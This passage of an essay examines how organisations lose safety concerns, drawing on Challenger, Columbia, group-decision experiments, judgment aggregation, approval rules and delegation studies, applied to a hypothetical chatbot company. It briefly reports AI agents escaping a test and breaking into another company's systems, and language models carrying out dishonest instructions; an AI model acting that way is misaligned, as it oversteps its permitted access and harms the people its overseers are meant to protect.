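The Rogers Commission mainly blamed management. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission was especially harsh on Mulloy and described "unrelenting pressure" for more shuttle flights. Boisjoly is blunter and blames "intense customer intimidation". He says that Thiokol's managers had no new data and that the fax they sent to justify the launch mostly supported not launching.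 Mason, however, testified that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, and that the break had brought out a point people had missed earlier, that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

Vaughan began with a view close to the Commission's. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says that from the Commission's report "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". After reading the original records in the National Archives, she concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures, which required numerical evidence for any recommendation, and Thiokol's charts did not meet that standard. The charts proposed a limit of 53°F but also included damage from a launch at 75°F and tests in which O-rings held at 30°F. Vaughan adds that managers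 who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when it would be warmer. But Thiokol's own forecast for the O-rings at 2 p.m. was 38°F, still far below the proposed limit, which weakens her argument.

Vaughan and Boisjoly also seem to contradict each other about the engineers. She writes that some of them favoured launching and that the Commission called only opponents to testify. He testified that nobody in the room in Utah ever spoke in favour. Both accounts could be true if the engineers who favoured the launch were elsewhere or kept quiet.

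Vaughan thinks the pressure affected everyone, including the engineers, who set themselves a tight deadline to avoid the expense of emptying a fuelled tank and never checked their charts together. But she also found that the engineers in Utah did not know they had support at the other two sites, which intimidation cannot explain. During Thiokol's break, people at those sites expected the company to hold firm, and Marshall's senior decision-maker was listing whom to call to cancel the launch. When the line reopened and Reinartz asked for comments, nobody spoke, so the other sites assumed that Thiokol was united.

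The two accounts probably explain different steps. Pressure explains much of why four managers who had heard the whole argument overturned it. Structural secrecy better explains why Aldrich heard nothing, because a manager who thinks his level has solved a problem has no obvious reason to report it. This doesn't fully excuse the Marshall managers. Aldrich testified that NASA's rules required staff to report critical problems to Level II. Whether the managers broke that rule depends on whether the seals counted as a critical problem, and after years of accepting the damage, the managers no longer thought they did.

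### Columbia's briefing slide

After Challenger, NASA changed its procedures and created a central safety office. But according to Vaughan, the office never received the direct authority the Commission had recommended, and safety staff at the space centres still got their funding from the projects they oversaw. In January 2003, during the launch of another shuttle, Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing another seven people.

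Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA treated it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had stopped noticing the danger because the strikes happened so often. After foam damaged a booster in 2002, the next readiness review restated earlier assessments, and Columbia's own review did not discuss the incident. While Columbia was in orbit, managers refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

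The engineers did brief managers on the possible damage, but one of their slides had a title beginning "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", which a busy reader would find reassuring. The slide's last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the damage model. That made the foam 640 times larger than anything in those tests, though later analysis reduced the figure to 400. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whom the Board consulted, suggested that a better title would have described the models as irrelevant.

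This doubt would count as surviving in the earlier calculation, since it was on the slide. But it had little effect, because the engineers put it at the bottom, under a title that suggested the opposite. The Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

### Why equals also miss what one member knows

At NASA the engineers were arguing with people who outranked them or paid their company, but experiments suggest that meetings of equals often lose information too.

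Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, the researchers divided A's good points among the members, two each, but let everyone see A's faults. These groups still had all the information between them, and could have found that A was best by sharing it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A was the choice of 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but only about 18% of the groups with divided information.

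Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 0.4 chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows comes up with probability 0.4. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or about 0.87, because it is missed only if all four leave it out. The discussion can therefore be mostly about what everyone already knows even if nobody hides anything.

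In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Leilani McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more facts that all members already knew than facts that only some knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Those facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that even people who received all the facts tended to stick with a preference they had formed beforehand, because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important.

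The chatbot company also has a hidden profile, with the tester's transcripts in one unit and the analyst's figures on teenagers in another. But the experiments don't show how often real committees go wrong. The researchers built their puzzles so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, which may seldom happen in ordinary work. The students also had little at stake and, unlike a tester who has just written a worried note, usually did not know that they held facts the others lacked.

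### Why people keep quiet

The students had little reason to fear speaking up, but employees often do. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Many also thought that speaking up would change nothing.

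Other people stay silent because of beliefs about what is proper at work. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) found that many employees assume they should not embarrass the boss in public or go over the boss's head, and that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem. This last assumption is especially harmful to early warnings, which come before the data. Boisjoly recalled that when he admitted having no more data, his general manager gave him a scolding look, as if to ask why he had told NASA that. Protected reporting channels may help people who fear punishment, but they do less for someone who thinks a worry isn't solid enough to report.

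When an employee keeps quiet out of fear, the moral reason is lost rather than suppressed, because the employee usually just wants to avoid trouble. A manager who glares at people until they stop talking is closer to suppressing it. The interviews show that silence is common, but they do not show how often an organisation loses a moral reason this way, because the concern people most often kept to themselves was about the competence of a colleague or boss.

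### The same pattern in AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most advanced AI systems are prone to the same kind of drift. They take four mechanisms from disaster research: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They find these in the Challenger launch, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, then look for each in AI development.

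Some of the parallels are close. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, its staff may take this as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe too, much as NASA took each shuttle's safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Safety and product teams work under different incentives, and a team that tests a model for dangerous behaviour may have no power to change its release. Companies also write and enforce many of the safety policies meant to restrain them, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees doing safety certification work for the regulator.

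Their evidence for the other parallels is thinner. They claim that the burden of proof in AI companies has shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. The works they cite include a 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, neither of which is based on observing a release decision. For structural secrecy, they rely largely on public statements by researchers who resigned. Those researchers had inside knowledge, but colleagues who stayed may have seen things differently. They also mention that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, but their argument depends more on whether staff had seen weak signals beforehand and explained them away.

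A more basic objection is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say they chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Without a comparison to organisations that had the same mechanisms and no disaster, it's hard to know how worried to be about them.

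Suppose that 1% of organisations with dangerous technology have a disaster in some period, and that all of these had the four mechanisms beforehand. If 80% of the organisations without a disaster also had them, finding the mechanisms in a company raises the estimated probability of disaster from 1% to about 1.25%. If only 10% did, the estimate rises to about 9%. Nobody knows whether 80% or 10% is closer for AI companies. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. They take this as support for their argument, but if the mechanisms are that widespread, finding them may not help identify which companies are heading for disaster.

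This objection weakens the prediction of disaster more than the claim that concerns get lost. An organisation can lose a moral reason through structural secrecy and still avoid disaster by luck, as NASA did on every flight with damaged seals before Challenger.

Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and they propose a way to distinguish this from normalisation. AI companies publish and periodically revise their safety policies. If the revisions follow new safety findings, the companies are probably learning. If they mostly loosen the rules after a competitor's move, that would suggest normalisation. Outsiders could make this comparison without waiting for an accident, although published policies would not show what became of a tester's note.

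## How voting and approval rules change the result

Suppose the chatbot company fixes its summaries, so that all three managers on the committee read the tester's whole note and the analyst's figures on teenagers before they vote. The decision on the update can still depend on how they count their votes.

### Three managers and two questions

The managers agree to hold the update back only if two claims are both true. Claim P is that the harm is real, meaning that the chatbot regularly coaches teenagers to skip meals and did not just do so in a few odd transcripts. Claim Q is that the company's filters are inadequate to stop it. The managers judge the claims like this:

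| | P: the harm is real | Q: the filters are inadequate | Hold the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 1–2 |

Each manager's views are consistent. But the committee as a whole accepts that the harm is real and that the filters won't stop it, and still votes against holding the update. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majorities accept each premise of an argument but a majority rejects its conclusion. It arises because A and B make up the majority for P while A and C make up the majority for Q, so only A accepts both premises.

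Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. The political theorist Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit showed that it is much more general. In one example from List and Pettit (2002), *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the workers at an employee-owned company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Each claim therefore passes 2–1, but all three employees vote against the guard because each thinks one of the conditions is not met.

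A manager can hold any of four combinations of views about P and Q. If each of the three managers were equally likely to hold any of them, independently of the others, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. Real managers talk to each other and look at the same evidence, so the true figure could be quite different.

The votes can also take place on different days. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The chatbot committee could accept P at one meeting and Q at the next, and its members might not notice at the third that releasing the update conflicts with both.

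### Why a better voting rule won't solve it

List and Pettit proved that the problem also arises under rules other than majority voting. They considered every rule for turning the members' yes-or-no judgements into the group's, and set out six conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet.

| Condition | What it requires | How the committee could give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are rational | Discuss the matter until the views fit together |
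| Anonymity | The rule treats members alike, so it doesn't matter who holds which view | Let the chair decide when the votes conflict |
| Systematicity | The group's judgement on each claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Vote on P and Q, and let the answers settle the decision |
| Completeness | For each claim on the agenda, the group accepts either the claim or its negation | Accept only claims with overwhelming support |
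| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its negation | No attractive way |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts every claim on the agenda that follows from what it has already accepted | No attractive way |

The theorem is that no rule can meet all six when two or more people judge P, Q and whether both are true.

The committee's own votes prove this for three members. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does the claim that P and Q are not both true, which B and C support. A rule that treats all members alike and all claims alike can depend only on how many supporters each claim has, so it must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because completeness then requires the committee to accept that the harm isn't real, that the filters are adequate, and that P and Q are both true.

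So the committee has to give something up. Discussion would help if it changed the right views. For example, if C came to think the filters were adequate, only A would accept Q, and the majority would consistently accept P, reject Q and release the update. But discussion won't necessarily change people's views in this way.

Requiring overwhelming support is safer, but it can leave a committee without a judgement. List and Pettit report that with *k* claims to vote on, a group stays consistent if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. This committee has three claims to settle (P, Q and whether both are true), so each would need the support of more than two-thirds of the members, which means all three managers. They don't all agree on any of the claims, so the committee would reach no judgement. Whether the update went out would then depend on the company's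 default, much as the Challenger launch depended on who had the burden of proof.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

In practice, the choice is often between two procedures. In premise voting, the managers vote on P and on Q, and hold the update if both pass. In conclusion voting, they vote only on whether to hold it. With the votes above, the managers would hold the update under premise voting and release it under conclusion voting. A chair who knows their views can therefore get either result by choosing the procedure.

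The managers can manipulate the result too. C wants to release the update. If everyone votes honestly on the premises, both pass and the committee holds the update. But if C votes against Q despite believing it, Q fails 1–2 and the update goes out. B could do the same by voting against P. Conclusion voting gives neither of them a reason to lie, since they can vote for the outcome they want.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, show that the danger of misreporting depends on what members care about. If the managers care most about the committee answering P and Q correctly, premise voting gives them no reason to misreport their views. If they care only about the decision, premise voting and conclusion voting lead to the same decision once everyone votes strategically. B and C can then do no better than to vote against both premises, so P and Q each fail 1–2 and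 the update goes out, as it would have under conclusion voting.

The minutes would be different, though. After strategic voting on the premises, they would record that the committee did not accept that the harm was real or that the filters were inadequate, even though two of the three managers believed each of these things. An investigator would probably conclude that the committee had looked into the danger and found little cause for concern. Conclusion voting would at least not have put false findings in the minutes.

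Accuracy is an argument for premise voting. Suppose each manager answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, and all their errors are independent. The chance that the committee makes the right decision is then:

| The truth | Right decision | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | Hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one is true | Release | 90.7% | 93.1% |
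| Neither is true | Release | 98.9% | 99.5% |

If P and Q are each as likely to be true as false, premise voting is right slightly more often overall, 90.1% of the time against 89.1%. The difference is much larger in the case that matters most for the teenagers, when the company should hold the update. Premise voting fails to hold it about 20% of the time, and conclusion voting about 30%. Premise voting also causes a few more unnecessary delays. A company that worries more about harm than delay has a reason to prefer premise voting, if its managers can be trusted to vote honestly.

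### Whether the committee lost a reason

On the definition used here, the dieting advice did not get lost between the votes, because all three managers read the note and considered it before deciding. B thought the filters would deal with the problem, and C did not believe the problem was real. They may have been wrong, but a single informed person would not have considered anything more.

The committee has no coherent explanation for what it did. If it publishes all three votes, it will have to explain why it released an update that, by its own findings, endangers teenagers and has no safeguard against that danger. Pettit has used cases like this to argue that some groups are agents in their own right, because to avoid such contradictions a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

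Premise voting can lose a reason, however, because nobody has to consider the whole case. Suppose all three managers think there is a 45% chance that the harm is real and, if it is, a 90% chance that the filters are inadequate. When the chair asks whether the harm is real, they all answer no, because they think it probably isn't. P fails 0–3 and the update goes out. Yet the managers' own estimates imply a chance of about 40% (0.45 × 0.9) that the chatbot will go on coaching teenagers to skip meals. All three might have thought this far too high a risk to take just to release the update a few weeks earlier, but the chair never asked them. If each manager answered only the questions on the agenda, nobody weighed the danger against the delay, even though everyone in the room had read about the danger.

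The problem comes partly from asking for yes-or-no judgements. List and Pettit prove their theorem for judgements of this kind and set aside degrees of confidence as a separate problem. Moral reasons often depend on degrees. A small chance of a terrible harm can be a strong reason against a release, and several minor concerns can together justify a delay that none would justify alone.

A supporter of premise voting could reply that whoever wrote the rule "hold only if P and Q" has already done the weighing. This reply works well for routine decisions, where the rule's author knew what kinds of harm to expect and how serious a delay would be, but it is weaker for a danger that nobody foresaw. The company could also change the question to "Is the harm likely enough to matter?", but the threshold depends on how bad the harm is, how well the filters work and how serious a delay would be. A manager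 who tries to answer this properly ends up weighing everything together, which the separate votes were meant to avoid.

In conclusion voting, each manager is supposed to weigh everything, but the vote leaves no record of their reasons. A committee can get some of the benefits of both methods by taking all three votes and continuing to talk if the results conflict. As List and Pettit point out, a group can restore consistency by giving up one of the premises instead of changing its decision. B and C might discuss why they disagree about the filters and find that one of them knows something the other doesn't.

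### How many people must approve

Many companies require one or more people to sign off each release instead of voting on it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the effect of such requirements when people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project must pass one reviewer and then another, with what they called a polyarchy, in which either reviewer can approve a project alone.

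If two reviewers each independently approve a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability *p*², and the polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two systems differ only when the reviewers disagree, so a company choosing between them only has to decide what should happen in those cases.

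Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to larger groups in which any set number of members must approve. Suppose that three reviewers judge a release independently, and that each would pass an unsafe release with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.9. Under majority rule, an unsafe release passes if exactly two reviewers approve it or all three do:

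3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

The other figures follow in the same way:

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe release passes | Chance that a safe release passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| All three must approve | 0.027 | 0.729 |
| Two of the three must approve | 0.216 | 0.972 |
| Any one of the three can approve | 0.657 | 0.999 |

The same three people, with the same abilities, let through 2.7% of unsafe releases when all three must approve and 65.7% when one approval is enough. Majority rule lets through fewer unsafe releases than a single reviewer does and also holds back fewer safe ones. Requiring all three approvals is much safer than majority rule, but holds back more than a quarter of the safe releases.

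The best rule depends on how common unsafe updates are and how much harm they do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates are unsafe. If the company requires three approvals instead of two, it will release about 19 fewer unsafe updates and hold back about 219 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe update is at least 12 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

Sah and Stiglitz measured good and bad by the organisation's own profit. A company that counts only lawsuits and lost customers might decide that an unsafe release is five times as bad, and choose majority rule. If it also counted the harm to the teenagers, it might decide on twenty times and require all three approvals. A company can neglect a moral reason when it chooses its approval rule, before anyone writes a note about a particular update.

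Requiring all three reviewers to approve the release has the same effect as letting any one of them veto it, which is roughly what stop authority means. The two rules differ in practice because, as Sah and Stiglitz note in the 1985 version of their paper, a veto works only if the reviewer tells the others about it. If a message is lost, the release waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule.

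### Why three approvals may be worth less than they seem

The figure of 2.7% depends on several assumptions, and most of the ways in which they fail make the reviewers less effective.

Reviewers may be less strict when a rule requires more approvals. In a 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, and found that they set a lower standard when two approvals were required than when one was enough. Each reviewer has a reason to do this, since someone else will check the project or already has. But if three reviewers each became lax enough to pass an unsafe release with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, the chance that all of them would pass it would rise from 2.7% to 12.5%.

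The model also assumes that every reviewer looks at the whole project. At the chatbot company, the security and legal reviewers would approve the update however much dieting advice it gave, because checking that advice isn't their job. If only the testing unit looks for this kind of harm, an unsafe update passes with probability 0.3, even though three units have approved it.

The most important assumption is that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. They won't if they all read the same summary. Suppose that a summary of an unsafe update leaves out the danger 25% of the time. When it does, the update looks safe, and each reviewer approves it with probability 0.9. When the summary includes the danger, each approves with probability 0.1. A single reviewer is then exactly as reliable as before, because

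0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

But the chance that all three approve is now

0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.183.

The three approvals let through 18.3% of unsafe updates, almost seven times as many as when the reviewers judged independently. If the reviewers relied completely on the summary, always approving when it left out the danger and never when it didn't, three approvals would protect the teenagers no better than one. The chain of four summaries described earlier dropped the tester's doubt about 59% of the time, more often than assumed here. At that rate, all three reviewers would approve an unsafe update about 43% of the time.

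Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that the theorem's conclusion fails when everyone relies on the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, a thousand jurors may be as badly misled as twelve. At best, the jury's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. In the example of the shared summary, majority rule would let through at least 25% of unsafe updates however many reviewers the company added.

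AI models that judge other models' work show how large this effect can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of questions, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made their mistakes independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their mistakes were independent.

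Kohli summarised this with a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than about 2.6. By the same formula, the three reviewers who share a summary are worth 1.4 independent ones when the update is unsafe.

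These results may not carry over directly to release decisions. Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings. The panel also included models such as GPT-4o that are now well behind the best. But even with 32 models on the same kinds of question, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only about two effective votes. Replacing at most two members of a small panel worked better, making its judgements considerably more varied and slightly more accurate. The strong models had been making the same mistakes, so the change helped even though the models removed were among the six most accurate individually and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower.

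The chatbot company could do something similar. If it added a fourth reviewer who read the same summary, and required all four to approve, the share of unsafe updates that got through would fall only from 18.3% to 16.4%. If it instead kept three reviewers and had one of them read the transcripts, the share would fall to 6.3%, assuming that reviewer made errors at the same rate as before but independently of the summary.

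## Whether people care less when a decision is shared

Most of the figures for approval rules depend on the assumption that reviewers who spot a danger act on it the same way whether they decide alone or with others. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1960s. They use the term "diffusion of responsibility" to describe people being less inclined to act on a problem when others could also act on it. The term covers at least three different effects.

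Suppose one of the chatbot company's three managers has read the tester's whole note and thinks the company should hold the update. She might still keep quiet for any of these reasons:

| Effect | What the manager might think | How an experimenter could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling less responsible | The committee is doing this, not me | Let someone else carry out the choice, but keep her influence and the risk of blame the same |
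| Being less likely to change the outcome | The other two will release it anyway | Change how much depends on her choice, and keep the choices secret |
| Expecting less blame | Nobody will single me out if it goes wrong | Change whether other people can punish her |

A manager who never saw the note would also keep quiet, but only because she lacked the information. A better summary would help her, but not a colleague who has read everything and expects to lose the vote. Of the three effects, only feeling less responsible means caring less. A manager who expects to lose may worry about the teenagers as much as she would if she were deciding alone.

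### A seizure over the intercom

The best-known experiment followed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses had supposedly watched without helping, though Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins later found no evidence that so many people had watched. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané recruited 59 women and 13 men from psychology courses at New York University. Each sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were recordings, and one of the supposed students then seemed to have a severe epileptic seizure.

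Eighty-five percent of the students who thought only they could hear the seizure reported it before the voice was cut off. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. The average time to respond rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The three groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

All the students heard the same seizure, so missing information cannot explain the difference, but any of the three effects could. Darley and Latané suggested three explanations: shared responsibility, shared blame and the thought that "somebody else must be doing something". Their design does not separate these.

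The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had made no difference to them, but they were less likely to help than students in smaller groups, so people may be poor judges of why they kept quiet.

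The victim was hardly worse off with more listeners, because there were more people who might help. If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84,

almost the same as the 85% for one person alone. Help would have come later, though. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having reported the seizure, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so.

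Later research confirmed the effect and found limits to it. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants in total. People were less likely to help when others were present, but the difference was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them, and this was more likely when more people were there.

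### Eight people and eight mice

One person is enough to report a seizure, but when a good outcome needs everyone's cooperation, people may think that acting well is futile. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students.

Of these, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10, in which case the experimenters would have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member could take €10, but all eight mice would die if even one person did. The members chose at the same time without talking, and nobody else learned who had chosen what. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, as the participants learned afterwards.)

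Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of people in groups. All 16 groups lost their mice, which makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was, because the rule let any one of a group's eight members cause the deaths. If group members had been as willing to refuse as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54^8, or about 0.7%, so almost every group would still have lost its mice.

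The extra selfishness does not require anyone to care less about mice. Suppose a woman would feel the deaths of the eight mice as badly as losing €40. Alone, she would refuse the €10. In a group, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the other seven will all refuse. Refusing then costs her €10 for certain and spares her an expected loss of only

0.2 × €40 = €8.

So she takes the money, although the mice matter to her exactly as much as before.

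The participants' choices fit this reasoning. Falk and colleagues asked them how likely it was that everyone else had refused, and those who thought it more likely refused more often themselves. From these answers, the researchers estimated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if deciding alone. But 17.9% of those who were certain that someone else would take the money still refused it.

People who took the money may have then adjusted their estimates to excuse themselves. To check this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders in a second experiment to guess the same odds, and on average their guesses were close to the participants' estimates. The second experiment involved 481 people and replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, or €120 for a group of eight. In some groups, members chose in turn and knew what earlier members had done. The table shows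 the percentage who took €10 for themselves.

| Setting | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Eight people choosing at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Eight people choosing in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person to choose in those groups | 43.3% | 76.7% |

In the first round, those who chose first took the money about as often as people deciding alone, although they were in a group of eight. Being in a group was apparently not enough to make people selfish. Once someone had taken the money, about 95% of the later members took it too. While the donation could still be saved, only about 32% took the money, slightly fewer than among people deciding alone. Before the second round, most first movers learned that their group had lost its donation, and far more of them then took the money.

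How far this applies to the chatbot company depends on its approval rule. In the mouse experiment, one person's choice was enough to kill the mice, as if any one reviewer could approve a release. If all three managers must approve, a manager who refuses always stops the update, so she can't tell herself that refusing is futile. Majority voting lies in between. If her two colleagues each have a 70% chance of voting for the release, independently, her vote decides the matter only when they disagree, which happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). However, requiring everyone's approval also lets each manager leave the unpleasant job of refusing to someone else, like a bystander.

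### Letting someone else choose

A manager can also share a decision by handing it to someone else. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

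People probably acted more selfishly through agents because they felt less responsible. The recipients could not punish anyone, and the people who hired agents could still influence the result by choosing whom to hire. The person hiring may feel that they have not made the selfish choice, and the agent may feel that they are only serving a client. But some of the effect may come from competition between agents, since clients could drop a generous agent for one who kept more for them.

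Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame directly, in experiments with 920 students in Zurich. In each group of four, one person could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and a second person and 1 each to two receivers. In the main version he could also hand the choice to the second person, who could not refuse it. One receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. The receivers' average punishments for an unfair division were:

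| Who made the unfair choice | Points taken from the first person | Points taken from the second person |
|---|---|---|
| The first person | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second person, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after delegation (separate version) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

People who delegated the choice to another person escaped most of the punishment. Total punishment hardly changed, at 5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it, so the blame moved to whoever made the final choice. Delegating to a die also reduced their punishment somewhat, compared with the 4.64 points people lost in that version for choosing unfairly themselves.

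People seemed to expect this. Of those who could delegate, 17% did so when receivers could not punish, and 56% did when receivers could. Delegation became more common over ten rounds with changing partners, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

Yet receivers who could punish were no worse off when delegation was allowed. In that case 61% of groups ended up with the equal division, compared with 63% when delegation was not allowed. The threat of punishment also made the divisions much fairer. Without it, only 20% of groups ended up with the equal division if delegation was allowed, and 35% if it was not. Only 6 of 35 people (17%) delegated when nobody could punish them, which is a small sign that some people also delegate to avoid making the selfish choice themselves.

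People can delegate to machines too. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (Nature, 2025), reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. When a machine reported for them and they only set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12–16% were honest. When they had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll, about three-quarters were honest.

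These people knew the true rolls and their instructions controlled the result, so a lack of knowledge or control does not explain the difference. A vague goal probably lets people profit from a lie without feeling that they asked for one. The effect also appeared when people had to delegate, so it did not arise only because dishonest people chose to. Language models also carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. AI agents that work in teams may leave problems for one another to handle.

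Similarly, a director who sets a company target never has to ask for the harm it may cause. The director can tell the product unit to increase the time people spend with the chatbot, and the unit may do so in ways that harm teenagers.

### A board that knew about the deaths

In these experiments people divided money, saved mice or reported dice rolls. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), J. Scott Armstrong gave mock company boards a decision much closer to a release. He based it on Panalba, an antibiotic that the American company Upjohn sold in the 1960s. Participants read that the drug caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, that competitors sold safer, equally effective drugs at about the same price, and that the regulator planned to ban Panalba. They had 45 minutes to choose one of five options, from recalling the drug at once to continuing to sell it while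 fighting the ban by legal and political means.

Almost 2,000 students and managers from ten countries took part, divided into boards of seven. None of the 57 boards in the standard version recalled the drug, and 79% chose to fight the ban, as the real company had done. When Armstrong described the case to 71 other people in a questionnaire, 97% called Upjohn's conduct irresponsible, and only 2% said that, as chairman, they would have done the same.

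These results do not establish that groups do what no individual would, because the people who answered the questionnaire did not act as directors, and nobody played a director deciding alone. Three of the seven board roles favoured Panalba from the start, whereas the questionnaire told people what Upjohn had done and asked them to judge it. A majority vote can also magnify a modest preference. If each of seven directors independently had a 65% chance of wanting to fight the ban, a majority would want to fight it on 80% of boards. This cannot explain the jump from 2% of individuals to 79% of boards, but it means the two figures are not directly comparable.

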